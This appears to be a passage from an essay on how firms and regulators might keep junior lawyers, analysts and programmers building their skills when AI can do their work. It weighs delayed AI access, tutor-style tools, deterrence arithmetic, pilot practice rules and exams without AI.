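Firms can also give staff time to learn during working hours. Law Gazette describes junior lawyers being told to spend 20% of their billable time studying AI, which would be 380 hours a year for someone expected to bill 1,900. But this mainly teaches them to use AI. The same article describes a programme at the law firm Kennedys that aims to replace some of the practice juniors used to get from first drafts and document review.

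A stricter approach is to delay access to AI. Smith (2026), in *Valon's AI onboarding rule*, reports that Valon, an AI company, has cut AI access for most new hires until their managers judge them competent. This adapts to each person better than requiring a fixed number of cases, but a short-staffed manager may be tempted to approve people early. The article appeared in October 2026, so it is too soon to know how well the rule works.

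An article in LeadDev proposes giving junior software engineers AI from the start but changing how they use it. They would use it first as a tutor, then as a copilot and finally as an accelerator, with less support as they gain experience. Beginners would still get some help from AI, but this approach is harder to enforce than a ban because the same chatbot that explains an error can also fix it.

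An employer can reduce that temptation by changing the tool. BCG describes an information services company whose internal AI tools show users where they need to apply their own judgement instead of giving them the solution. Other firms put false answers into training exercises to see whether staff catch them. The best evidence for tools that withhold the solution still comes from Bastani and colleagues' school trial, in which a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary one. But workers could switch to an ordinary chatbot when a deadline approaches.

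In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, Beck argues for giving juniors more help from AI. Suppose 20% of juniors leave each year. If they take 24 months to produce more than they cost, 36% leave before the firm recovers its investment. If AI cuts that time to nine months, only 15% do. Restricting AI could therefore make firms less willing to hire juniors.

These numbers are illustrative, and they depend on what juniors have learned after nine months. If they have used AI to learn how the software works, both they and the firm gain. But juniors who have only had AI write their code may cover their costs without becoming the senior engineers the firm will need later.

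Restrictions could also drive away experienced staff, judging by the developers who refused to join METR's follow-up trial. A firm that wants people to practise will probably find it easier to set aside a few hours a month for it than to ban AI.

### When voluntary restraint fails

A worker who decides to practise may lose out to colleagues who don't. In Stackpole's article *'AI gravity' is pulling you toward dependency. Here's how to push back*, MIT professor Eric So argues that it is getting harder to tell when peers use AI, and that people trying to stand out find it difficult to resist the pressure to be more productive. He recommends valuing the struggle of hard work and using AI as a tutor. Both may help someone whose job allows them to work more slowly, but neither changes who gets promoted.

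A rule can change that if breaking it costs more than it gains:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

In the original promotion contest, each analyst gained 4 by delegating, whatever the other did. If the manager catches one delegator in five, the penalty has to be above 20, the value of the promotion, to deter delegation. If a test taken without AI catches four in five, a penalty above 5 is enough. A small team whose members know each other's work may not need a formal test.

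When workers hide their AI use, mistakes are less likely to be caught. If the firm bans AI for juniors, the analyst's colleague could use it on his phone and retype the answer. His manager would then think he had written the report himself and might check it less carefully. The colleague would also find it harder to ask for help with an AI answer he didn't understand. It isn't clear how many workers would do this, but some people copied the AI's labels in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that some would. Employers who test what workers can do don't have to police every tool those workers use.

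The rule also has to cover everyone who competes for the same reward. An agreement within the analyst's team doesn't help her if she is competing with people in ten other teams for promotion. A firm that spends 5% of its working time on practice may lose clients to a cheaper rival, unless clients can see the benefit. A professional body or regulator could require every firm to spend this time on practice. Such a requirement is easiest to justify when mistakes harm outsiders and people still need the skill to prevent them. It is much harder for a skill that AI may soon make unnecessary, because clients would keep paying for the practice until someone repealed the rule.

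Aviation has some binding rules of this kind. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots who go more than six months without practice can't fly under instrument rules. The regulator can enforce this because pilots need a licence, and airlines can test them in simulators. Most analysts and programmers don't need a licence, so a regulator couldn't enforce a practice rule on them in the same way.

Requiring lawyers to check AI's work wouldn't ensure that they could do it well. Artificial Lawyer's *Broken Ladder* (2026) warns that regulators and insurers increasingly demand human checks, while juniors who skip research and drafting may never learn to spot the mistakes. A periodic exam without AI would test their ability to check AI's work more directly.

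An exam could make employers less willing to fund practice, though. Rival firms would see from a public certificate how much the analyst had learned, so she could ask for higher pay or leave. A profession that introduced an exam could also require employers to provide the practice, much as US airlines have to train their pilots in manual manoeuvres.
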